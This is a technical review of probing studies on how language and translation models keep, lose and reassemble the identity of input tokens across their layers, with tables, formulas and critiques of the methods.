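The language model peaked at layer 2 on all four labels. Blevins and colleagues suggest that its upper layers replace syntax with information about word probabilities. The translation encoder kept improving up to its top layer only on the labels for the two larger phrases. It also did worse on a further test, which was to tell whether two words are directly linked by grammar. Its accuracy there peaked at 73% in layer 1 and then dropped to 63%. Voita and colleagues cite the steady improvement to support their account, but it holds for only part of the syntax tested. The two models also differed in size and training data, so the trend within each model is more reliable than the difference between them.

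### Why feeding the word in again still helps

Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2019), in *Widening the Representation Bottleneck in Neural Machine Translation with Lexical Shortcuts*, found that supplying the source word again at later layers improves translation. This should be redundant if the encoder already keeps the word, but their explanation is that carrying it through every layer takes up space that the model could use for context.

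Their lexical shortcuts connect the embeddings to every self-attention step in the encoder and decoder. An ordinary layer computes its keys K from the states of the layer below. The modified layer computes further keys K* directly from the embeddings and mixes the two:

r = sigmoid(K* + K + b)

K′ = r ⊙ K* + (1 − r) ⊙ K

Here b is a learned bias, ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element, and the gate r lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes the values in the same way. The shortcut directly supports the state role, because attention can retrieve a position's word even if that position's hidden state no longer carries it. In a stronger variant called feature-fusion, the layer computes both K and K* from the embedding and the lower state together.

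Feature-fusion raised BLEU by 0.9 on average over five translation directions. The team also compared other connections, here with average scores from English to German:

| Added connections | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| From two layers below, instead of from the embeddings | 31.3 |
| From source embeddings to the decoder's cross-attention | 31.5 |
| From embeddings to self-attention (feature-fusion) | 32.0 |
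| To both cross-attention and self-attention | 31.4 |

The connections from two layers below add as many parameters as the lexical shortcuts but help less, so most of the shortcuts' benefit comes from access to the word itself.

To measure how much of the input token the hidden states kept, Emelin and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on each layer to recover it. The probe was less accurate in models with shortcuts, for both English-to-German and English-to-Russian translation. In the ordinary models, the decoder's states retained less of their own input token than the encoder's did beyond the first few layers. A decoder is a left-to-right predictor, so this repeats the 2019 contrast inside a single model and with a trained probe. Another possible reason, which Emelin and colleagues suggest, is that the decoder also has to store what it receives from the encoder.

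The evidence that space is the constraint is mixed. Doubling the width of the hidden states reduced the gain from feature-fusion from 1.0 BLEU to 0.1, as expected if the wider states had room for both word and context. But halving the width left the gain at 1.0, when tighter space should have increased it. Models with shortcuts chose the right sense of an ambiguous word 89.5% of the time, against 88.8% for models without them, which is consistent with their having more room for context.

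In *Understanding and Improving Encoder Layer Fusion in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave each decoder layer a learned mixture of all the encoder's layers, including the embeddings. The top decoder layer put the most weight on the embeddings. Removing them from a trained model's mixture made its output much worse, and some of it was fluent text with no basis in the source. This doesn't show that an ordinary encoder loses the word, because a model trained with direct access to the embeddings has less need to keep the word in its upper layers, as the probes by Emelin and colleagues found, and so would do worse without that access. The gain over an ordinary model is a fairer measure, and it was modest, from 33.8 to 34.5 BLEU for Romanian to English.

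### How much translation happens in the encoder

The upper layers of an encoder could also replace the source word with its translation. Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) tested this on a frozen English-German model in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*. They used the decoder's cross-attention weights to align an encoder layer's states with the German words, and trained a linear map to convert the states into a form that the decoder's output stage could use. Decoder layers need no alignment, so they used only the map there. The table shows how often the output stage then chose the correct German token.

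| Layer | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 40.7% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 47.1% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | 49.2% | 70.8% |

Embeddings ignore context, so a linear map from them works much like a dictionary. It scores 40.7%, and six layers of context add 8.5 points. Some of the score comes from the alignment and the trained map, because an encoder with random weights reached 23.7%, but this figure was the same at the embeddings and at the top layer. English and German also share many word pieces, which makes some translations trivial, but results from Czech to English were similar, rising from 41.9% to 49.4%.

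These figures are consistent with the gentle fall in token identity measured in 2019. To produce "waren", the encoder must still distinguish "were" from "are", but it could merge "big" with "large". Its states can therefore predict the German word better while losing some distinctions between English words. Similarly, a 2018 study by Bisazza and Tump, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that translation encoders captured the grammatical features of source words only to the extent that these carried over directly to the target words.

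Word translation accuracy also rose through every layer of a deeper encoder, reaching 50.4% in a model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers. This model translated slightly better than the one with six of each (28.5 BLEU against 28.0). It was also 2.3 times as fast, because the encoder runs only once while the decoder runs again for every target token.

### Larger multilingual encoders

Most of this evidence is old and comes from small models. The experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and most of the Transformers in them have 60 to 105 million parameters. The few studies of newer encoders use the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 model for translating between 200 languages. This version has 12 encoder layers and about 256,000 vocabulary entries, and is still small by current standards.

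*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) warns against averaging cross-attention weights to find out which source words a translation model's decoder uses, because some tokens occur in every sentence and attract inflated weights that dominate the average.

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) gives the decoder the output of a lower encoder layer in place of the top layer's output. Translation quality rose sharply about halfway up the encoder for translation into English and from English into French, Italian or Dutch. There was no such jump for translation from English into Xhosa or Zulu.

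One of their examples is the sentence "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC". From layer 1's output, the decoder produced a French sentence about pausing a conversation on television. The name "Siminoff" first appeared at layer 5 and stayed in the translation at every later layer, while the French for "late" appeared only at layer 11. A decoder can't guess an unusual surname from context, so layer 5 and every layer above it must have encoded the name. By the data-processing inequality, layers 1 to 4 must have held it too, in a form the decoder couldn't use.

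A multilingual encoder may make common source words harder to identify. The decoder must produce the same Russian word whether the source has "dog" or "Hund", so training can push the encoder to merge the two. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) measured the cosine similarity between states for the same concept in different languages, using 101 basic concepts. With each word placed in the same English sentence, the average across 39 languages rose from 0.35 after the first layer to 0.86 after the eleventh.

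NLLB-200's encoder gives translations of a word such as "dog" final states that are far from identical, so the states hold more than the shared concept. When Mathewson entered words from 135 languages one at a time, the concept accounted for 45% of the variation among the final states, the language for 26%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 30%. More than half of the variation therefore separates words that share a meaning, though only a trained probe could establish whether it identifies the exact token.

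The last layer partly reverses the merging. Similarity between translations fell from 0.86 to 0.80 in that layer. The drop was mainly in pronouns and verbs, whose grammar differs most between languages, while concrete nouns such as "dog" and "tree" stayed as close as before. The average distance between different concepts also grew by 47%, so the decoder reads states that separate meanings more clearly than those one layer below.

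## Probes of present-day language models

The models behind today's chatbots and coding tools are mostly left-to-right and have billions of parameters, making them much larger than the translation encoders and most of the masked models described so far. Probes of recent open models confirm that the identity of the input token fades on the way up, but often less steadily than the 2019 result predicts. In several model families, identity is hardest to read around the middle layers and partly returns before the top.

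### The base form of a word

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probes 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At every layer, one probe predicts a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and another predicts its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The English texts contain 54,816 words with 7,848 different base forms, but only eight kinds of inflection.

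They used a linear and a non-linear probe for each task. The linear one is a ridge regression. If each row of X is a hidden state, and the same row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 everywhere else, the probe's weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ, set to 0.01, discourages large weights. For a new state, the probe picks the label with the highest score. The non-linear probe is a small network with a hidden layer of 64 units. The table shows the percentage of English base forms that the linear probe named correctly at five depths.

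| Model | Kind | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Encoder | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT Large | Encoder | 89.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | Encoder | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Left-to-right | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Left-to-right | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Left-to-right | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
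| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-to-right | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Left-to-right | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left-to-right | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

In every model, the base form is harder to read at the top than at the bottom. In the older left-to-right models, GPT-2 and Pythia, it gets harder to read with every step up the layers, as in the 2019 curve. But in all ten newer models that Li and Subramani tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, the linear probe did better at 75% depth than at 50%.

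Inflection stayed readable at all five depths. The linear probe's accuracy in BERT Base was 93.4% at the bottom, 97.7% halfway up and 95.1% at the top, and no English model fell below 89% at any depth. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this is partly because the task is easier, with eight possible labels instead of thousands. Tense could survive even if the base form were lost, for example in a network that merged "walked" with "jumped".

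Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, also point out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word itself, because many words almost always belong to one category. They therefore reversed the procedure and predicted BERT's hidden states from a list of features. At every layer, leaving out the features for word form and meaning worsened the predictions more than leaving out those for syntax. By this measure, the word accounts for more of the variation in BERT's hidden states than its grammatical role does. Shen and colleagues advise caution about such rankings, because a feature set with more dimensions can explain more of the variation.

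Li and Subramani also probed versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved during pretraining, and found that probes identified the base form more accurately in early versions than in later ones. Training therefore makes the word harder to read, as it did for neighbouring words in Zhang and Bowman's recurrent networks. In the middle layers, probes identified the base form only about 20% to 40% of the time from the output of the attention heads alone, compared with 60% to 90% from the residual stream. This is consistent with the residual connections carrying the word to later layers while attention brings in context.

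### What the control task measures

To check how far a probe learns its task by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, each distinct word form gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Walk" might get label 17 and "walked" label 4. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

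selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Li and Subramani found selectivities of about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but much lower ones for the base form, for example 0.13 halfway up BERT Base, and often close to zero. They conclude that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. Low selectivity is usually interpreted this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also treats it as a sign that a probe may have exploited spurious features.

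Low selectivity isn't a warning sign, though, when the question is about token identity. The probe receives only a hidden state from a sentence it hasn't seen, so it can reliably give "walked" its random label only if that state identifies the exact form. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, and questioned the assumption that such a score reflects only the probe. Pimentel and colleagues had already objected that the best model for a control task is one that memorises word types. Naming the base form is almost the same task as the control task, because nearly every form has one fixed base form. The real labels help only when a probe can apply what it learned from "walked" to "walking".

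If this is right, selectivity should depend on how many forms share a base form. The table gives a rough check, using published figures for the linear probe halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Word forms per base form | Selectivity for the base form |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.104 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.121 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.218 |
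| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.003 |

Five of the six languages, all but Turkish, are in the expected order. Chinese words hardly inflect, so the real and random tasks are nearly identical and selectivity is zero, even though the probe correctly predicts 84% of the base forms. Turkish has the smallest dataset and the least certain results in the study. Li and Subramani describe a drop in accuracy from 95% to 25%, but in their layer-by-layer figures every linear probe for Turkish scores at least 61% at the top layer.

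Accuracy on the random labels therefore also measures identity, and more strictly than accuracy on base forms, because the probe must tell "walk" from "walked". It can be calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real labels, and it follows the same course through the layers as accuracy on base forms. In BERT Base it falls from 76% in the bottom layer to 53% in the middle and 41% at the top. In Gemma 2 it falls from 91% to 56%, rises to 63% at three-quarters of the depth and ends at 60%.

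### Why the encoders show no rebuilding

These results conflict with the masked model's late recovery in the 2019 experiment. Here the encoders decline most steeply, and none of them recovers.

The difference between a base form and a token can't explain this. A linear probe that can identify every word form can also identify the base form by adding up the scores of "walk", "walks", "walked" and so on, so any rebuilding of the exact word should have shown up in the base-form results. It should have shown up even more clearly on the random labels, where BERT's accuracy also fell at every step.

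Li and Subramani probed only the last piece of a word that the model splits into several tokens, which could make some words hard to identify. This affects the encoders least, because BERT splits 7% of the English words and DeBERTa V3 2%, compared with 36% for Llama 3.1 and 42% for GPT-2. The paper's text states the opposite, but its own figures clearly contradict it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that the last piece takes in information from the earlier ones within about two to five layers in Llama 2.

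With the linear probe, DeBERTa V3 has the lowest top-layer accuracy of all the English models, 30.9%, and the non-linear probe reaches only 31.8%. The training objective offers a good explanation. DeBERTa V3 is trained with the method of an earlier model, ELECTRA, in which a small masked model replaces some of the words and the main network classifies the word at every position as original or replaced. BERT has to predict the original word at its visible targets, whereas DeBERTa V3 only has to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs the word to compare it with its context, but can drop the word after that.

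This can't explain BERT itself, because its training does include unchanged targets. The best explanation is probably that the tests differ. The 2019 tests relied on distances between states, while trained probes can pick out identity even when something else dominates those distances. The maps that Brunner and colleagues trained also showed no late recovery in BERT. If both kinds of result are right, "reconstruction" means that the top layers of a masked model make the token more prominent again without making it easier to extract.

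The choice of words may also contribute. Voita and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent subwords, averaging 5,000 occurrences each. The English probes had about seven occurrences per base form, almost all of them nouns, verbs and adjectives, and rare words caused most of the errors. A probe with so few examples could easily miss a recovery. Running both kinds of test on the same words and layers of BERT would easily separate the two explanations.

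One model, mT5, does show a late rise, but only with the non-linear probe. mT5 is a multilingual encoder-decoder model trained to fill gaps in text. Between 75% depth and the top, the non-linear probe improved in all six languages, for example from 68.6% to 72.2% in English and from 58.7% to 66.1% in Chinese, while the linear probe got worse in all six. The information could have moved into a form that only the non-linear probe can use. But the non-linear probe was unreliable in top layers. In the smallest GPT-2, it identified only 7.5% of the base forms from states where the linear probe identified 53%, so the failure must lie in the probe. A gain of a few points in mT5 is therefore weak evidence that the model rebuilt anything.

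### A probe for the token itself

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested the input token directly in six models. Four were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), each in a pretrained version and a version further trained to follow instructions. The other two were Qwen3-Embedding (8 billion) and KaLM, which is built from Gemma 3. Both are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison.

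Their probe first applies a learned linear map to the hidden state h:

z = Wh + b

The probe then compares z with the model's input embedding of every token in the vocabulary, using cosine similarity, and turns the similarities into probabilities. Training starts with W as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, and adds a small penalty for moving far from it. The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 50-token passages from Wikipedia. This test is harder than that of Brunner and colleagues, whose map only had to choose among the tokens of the same input.

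The probe identified tokens very accurately in the earliest layers. Accuracy then fell, reaching its lowest point at about 40% to 60% of the network's depth, according to Rizwan and colleagues. It partly recovered in the later layers and dropped again near the top. The base-form results for the newer left-to-right models show the same pattern, although they come from a different probe and different texts.

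The final drop fits the 2019 account, because the top of a left-to-right model serves only to predict the next token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) observed the change in Gemma 2 without a trained probe, by finding the entries in its embedding table closest to each state. Gemma 2 uses the same table for input and output, so a state can match either the current token or the next one. Across 1,000 passages, the better match switched from the current token to the next around layer 17 of 26, though individual words differed. In one passage, the state at "musical" still matched "musical" at layer 20 and then changed to "instrument", while several other positions matched nothing meaningful from about layer 7 onwards.

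Layer 17 is about two-thirds of the way up the model, and at three-quarters of the depth, Li and Subramani's linear probe still identified 79% of the base forms. The current word therefore remains readable after the next word has replaced it in the directions that the output uses.

### What a late rise can mean

The partial recovery is puzzling in a left-to-right model because a position can't retrieve a copy of its own token from elsewhere. The data-processing inequality determines which explanations of a rise are possible.

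Let T be the token at some position and C the text before it. Let h be the state at that position after one layer and h′ the state after the next. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes, each layer starts from the previous layer's states and combines them through attention that looks only backwards. So the network computes h′ from h and from the states at earlier positions, and those depend on C alone. Once C is known, h′ is a function of h, and therefore

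I(T; h′ | C) ≤ I(T; h | C)

where "| C" means that we count only what a state adds for someone who already knows the preceding text. In this sense, no later state can hold more about its own token than an earlier one did.

A probe doesn't know the preceding text, however, and for a probe the limit is slightly looser. Since h′ depends only on h and C,

I(T; h′) ≤ I(T; h) + I(T; C | h)

The last term is the information that the preceding text could add about the token beyond what h contains. It is zero if h already identifies the token. Suppose h at "were" in "The dogs were loud" has kept only that the word is a form of "be". The plural "dogs" can then rule out "is" and "was", so the next state may contain more information about the token than h does. But this inference from context would be wrong if the text read "The dogs was loud".

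When a probe does better at a later layer, there are thus two possibilities. Either the layers have put information that was there all along into a form that suits the probe, or they have added a guess from the preceding text. (With words of several tokens, the preceding text includes the beginning of the word, so the guess can be very good. In Russian, accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B leaps from 31.5% at the bottom to 96.0% a quarter of the way up.)

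The smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gives a clear case of reformatting. Between 50% and 75% depth, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.4%, while the non-linear probe's slipped from 90.1% to 88.6%. The middle layer therefore already contained the word's identity, but in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

The result for Gemma 2 is less clear because both probes improved over the same layers, the linear one from 69.4% to 79.2% and the non-linear one from 73.2% to 81.2%. Either both probes missed information at the halfway point, or the model added guesses after it. The linear probe improved in all ten newer models but the non-linear probe in only five, so reformatting probably accounts for much of the rise. A direct test would sort the words by how predictable they are from the preceding text. If the recovery were just as large for unpredictable words, guessing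 couldn't be the cause.

The shape of the hidden states may explain why the middle layers are hard to read. Halfway up the same small Qwen2.5 model, Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation among the states. Some activations are as large as 8,000, compared with around 30 to 40 in Llama 3. With so much of the variation in one direction, clustering and nearest-neighbour searches could easily miss the word that a non-linear probe identifies nine times out of ten. The 2019 method might therefore indicate a severe loss of identity in such a layer even if hardly any was lost.

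Rizwan and colleagues also found that their low point coincides with compression. The states of a passage occupied the fewest directions in the middle layers and more again towards the top.

Compression can't be the whole explanation, because KaLM has a similar low point while its measure of compression stays roughly constant. KaLM is also the only model in the study to which the derivation doesn't apply, because its developers changed Gemma 3's attention to let every position attend to all the others. A position could therefore retrieve its token from a later one, as in BERT. A recovery in KaLM might be a real gain in information, or it might equally be a pattern inherited from Gemma 3, as with the diffusion model Dream and Qwen2.5.

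### Shared wording still sways similarity

If tokens are hard to identify in the middle layers, the states there might reflect meaning more than wording. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences, such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that changes "open" to "closed". The model passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were unrelated to meaning or wording, it would pass one time in three.

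The team compared the sentences at every layer, using either the average of all token states or the state of the last token. They took 125,000 comparisons from the CounterFact dataset, where the distractor concerns a different person or thing, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++, where the distractor changes or swaps an object, a property or a relation.

Shared wording misled the models at every depth, most often in the middle layers where the probe identified tokens least accurately. With averaged states, performance typically dipped in those layers and recovered in the upper ones. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions performed almost equally in the lower half of the layers, but the instruction-tuned versions improved faster in the upper half. The embedding models passed nearly every CounterFact comparison but still did poorly on SugarCrepe++ comparisons where only a property or a relation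 changed.

So a token can be hard to identify and still strongly influence distances. It may matter that the probe has to identify a single token out of the whole vocabulary, while two sentences can end up close together because many of their words have left small, similar traces. Conversely, in a speech model that Shen and colleagues trained to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds in the top layers, although those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation among the states.

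Wording also influences the automatic scoring of summaries. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares the hidden states of individual tokens. Rizwan and colleagues tested it with hidden states from layer 40 of a large DeBERTa model. For each of 500 news articles, they had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

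They found a smaller effect when editing facts stored in Llama 3. After 2,000 edits, the model's most likely answer changed for 56.6% of unrelated questions worded like the edited ones and for 49.3% of those worded differently. Most of the unintended change therefore did not depend on the wording.

### Encoders and decoders compared by other properties of words

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) make a broader comparison between five encoders, including BERT Large, RoBERTa Large and DeBERTa V3, and five left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used linear probes at each layer to predict 58 properties of English words, such as how frequent, concrete or pleasant they are. Most of the scores for these properties came from human ratings or reaction times.

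Properties of the word itself, like frequency, were easiest to read in earlier layers, and emotional or sensory properties in later layers. The order was similar across all ten models, but the top layers did poorly in the left-to-right models. By plain accuracy, the best layer for a property was in the last fifth of the network 0.5% of the time in the left-to-right models and 29.7% of the time in the encoders. An even spread would give 20%. The 2019 account predicts this contrast, since it expects information about the input word to remain near the output in encoders but not in left-to-right models.

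With selectivity instead of accuracy, the encoders' share shrinks to 7.4%, while that of the left-to-right models stays below 1%. Tikhomirova and Wulff prefer selectivity, which they compute by subtracting the probe's score on shuffled ratings from its score on the real ones. The shuffled score is below zero because the probe fits noise, so subtracting it raises selectivity more at layers where the probe fits more noise. Accuracy therefore seems the better guide to what a user could read from a layer, though the size of the contrast between encoders and left-to-right models depends on the choice of measure.

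Scale and later training may also contribute to the contrast. The encoders have 300 to 570 million parameters, and two of them are embedding models, whereas the matched Ettin pairs differ in neither size nor data. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that models of the same kind often differed more from each other than the two kinds did. How they obtained a word's vector mattered about as much as the choice of model. Averaging a word's states over 50 sentences gave better predictions than using the word alone, and accuracy then stayed within 10% to 20% of its peak through much of the network. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each sentence and keeps what the word's states have in common, so the flatter curves suggest that much of the apparent loss in single states occurs because context obscures the word.

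## Words split into several tokens: early loss in Llama models

Averages over many tokens hide a difference between whole-word tokens and fragments. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps "fish" whole but splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of the four pieces means north or east, and two are misleading, since "he" is usually a pronoun and "astern" means behind a ship.

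To predict what follows "northeastern", a model has to learn what the whole sequence of four tokens stands for, because it can't work out the word's meaning by adding them up. In a left-to-right model, only the position of the last token, "astern", and later positions have access to all four.

A model sometimes fails to assemble a word from its tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* took "advanced", a single token in Llama 2, and split it artificially in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted almost the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

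### The drop at the last token

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At each layer, separate probes predicted the current token, the next token, and each of the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents.

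In their main test, Feucht and colleagues used prompts about named subjects from the CounterFact dataset, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3. At the last token of a subject, both that token and the ones before it became much harder to read by about layer 10. Earlier work had found that models gather facts about a subject at its last token, so one might have expected "Star" to be readable at "Wars" in "Star Wars".

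Other tokens in the same prompts showed no drop like this, and the first and middle tokens of a subject showed a milder one. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still recover the token before it nearly 100% of the time. The sharp drop appeared again at the last tokens of names and multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles. On ordinary text from the Pile, the current and previous tokens gradually became harder to recover while the next token became easier to recover, much as in the 2019 curve.

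The drop doesn't seem to come from the probes having seen few names in training, since that should also make them fail on the names' first and middle tokens. The team also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median was zero for both subjects and other sequences, and the drop remained after the team removed the few common sequences.

These checks don't rule out that the token's identity survives in a form the probes miss. Each probe has one set of weights per vocabulary entry, trained on tokens of all kinds, with an average of only 13 examples per entry for Llama 2 and 3 for Llama 3. Such a probe could miss "astern" at the end of "northeastern" if the model represents it differently there than as a separate word. A probe trained only on the last tokens of split words might do better. "Erasure", the team's name for the drop, therefore means that a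 general-purpose linear probe can no longer identify the token.

### The erasure score

If the drop marks the places where a model has assembled a word, it might reveal which sequences the model treats as words. Feucht and colleagues turned this idea into a score. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, it is

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) · δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs from p to q and i takes the values −1 and −2. The term δ(t, i) is the fall, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe reading the state at t gives to the true token i places away. The sign s is +1 if that token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. The score is high when tokens inside the sequence become harder to read and tokens just before it do not.

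In the phrase "abrupt, dramatic use", Llama 2 splits "dramatic" into "dram" and "atic". The two tokens before "dramatic" are "rupt" and a comma. The sum has five terms. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, but they add up to the score the team reported for this word.

| State read | Token to recover | Location | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
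| "atic" | "atic" | Inside | 0.98 | 0.04 | +0.94 |
| "atic" | "dram" | Inside | 0.90 | 0.03 | +0.87 |
| "atic" | comma | Before | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| "dram" | comma | Before | 0.35 | 0.90 | +0.55 |
| "dram" | "rupt" | Before | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

The contributions total 2.91, and dividing by 5 gives 0.582.

The real score also shows a weakness of the formula, which measures more than erasure. The two inside terms can contribute at most 2, so at least 0.91 of the total must have come from the outside terms, which rise when tokens before the word become easier to read. A two-token sequence could score 0.6 with no erasure if its three outside terms rose from 0 to 1.

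To list a model's apparent vocabulary, the team took 500 documents from each source and divided each document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. They then kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once.

| Model and text | Sequences found | Share that are multi-token words or names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% |
| Llama 2, Pile | 1,658 | 29.7% |
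| Llama 3, Wikipedia | 892 | 5% |
| Llama 3, Pile | 819 | 3% |

For Llama 2 on Wikipedia, 30.6% of the sequences the method found were multi-token words and 14.3% were names (precision). The method found only 1.6% of the multi-token words and 1.6% of the names in the articles (recall). For Llama 3, recall was 0.1% or less.

Some of this is due to how words were counted. A word that occurred only once could not be on the list, and the team's reference list left out phrases such as "gold medalists", which Llama 3 may well treat as units. Llama 3's vocabulary is also four times as large as Llama 2's, so it splits fewer common words. Even so, the method misses more than 98% of the known words, so although the drop is clear on average, we can't rely on it to identify which individual words a model has assembled.

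### How the pieces become a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models assemble words from their pieces. It artificially splits single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compares the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. In Llama 2, the closest embedding was often that of the intact word from layer 8 onwards. The share of words matched this way peaked at more than 80% in layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the state was turning into a prediction of the next token. When typing errors caused the splits, the model still matched about 40% of the words to their correct spelling.

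A word like "northeastern" has no single embedding to compare a hidden state with, so the team took the state at the word's last token and inserted it as a single input vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the complete word.

The new prompt contained no other trace of the word, so if the model can write "northeastern" from the state at "astern", that one vector determines all four pieces. The tokenizer always splits a given word in the same way, so a state that identifies the word also identifies its last token, whether or not a linear probe can recover that token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, likewise regenerated multi-token names from hidden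 states, including names that the models had not met in training. At least in the layers where these tests succeed, the hidden state still contains the information about the pieces, but in a different form.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the model assembles a split word in two steps. Attention first brings information from the earlier tokens to the last one. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then that attention fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. When the team removed these additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of additions at random made almost no difference.

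The model also uses the assembled word. Llama 2 named the right capital for 88% of countries whose names had been split in two. Removing additions at random lowered this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

### Other model families

Kaplan and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama 3, Mistral and Yi, which have much the same design as Llama 2. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* tested twelve models from eight families and found both steps in all of them.

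The researchers swapped attention outputs between words that end in the same token. For example, "poor" is split into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", so the model can distinguish the two words at "or" only through attention. They replaced the attention output at "or" in the run on "error" with the one from the run on "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs in Llama 2, this swap in the second layer alone moved the state near the output 53% of the way towards the other word. A comparable swap between ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

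How many layers this takes depends on how the model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the weights of GPT-2, a model of the second kind, without running any text through it. They found structure for joining word pieces in its first-layer attention weights.

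The studies disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* gradually scaled the feed-forward output up from zero and found that the match with the intact word improved smoothly, with no threshold at which a stored word suddenly appeared. The disagreement is limited, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and allow several vectors to combine into one word. The newer study covers only words that have a single-token form, so it doesn't show whether "northeastern" behaves the same way.

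Models can assemble longer words in stages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied 14 languages, mainly using Qwen3. When the name "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", "Lay" was recoverable at the second token after the first layer, and the full name at the third token after the fifth. Such assembly matters more outside English. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many Qwen3 tokens as English for the same content.

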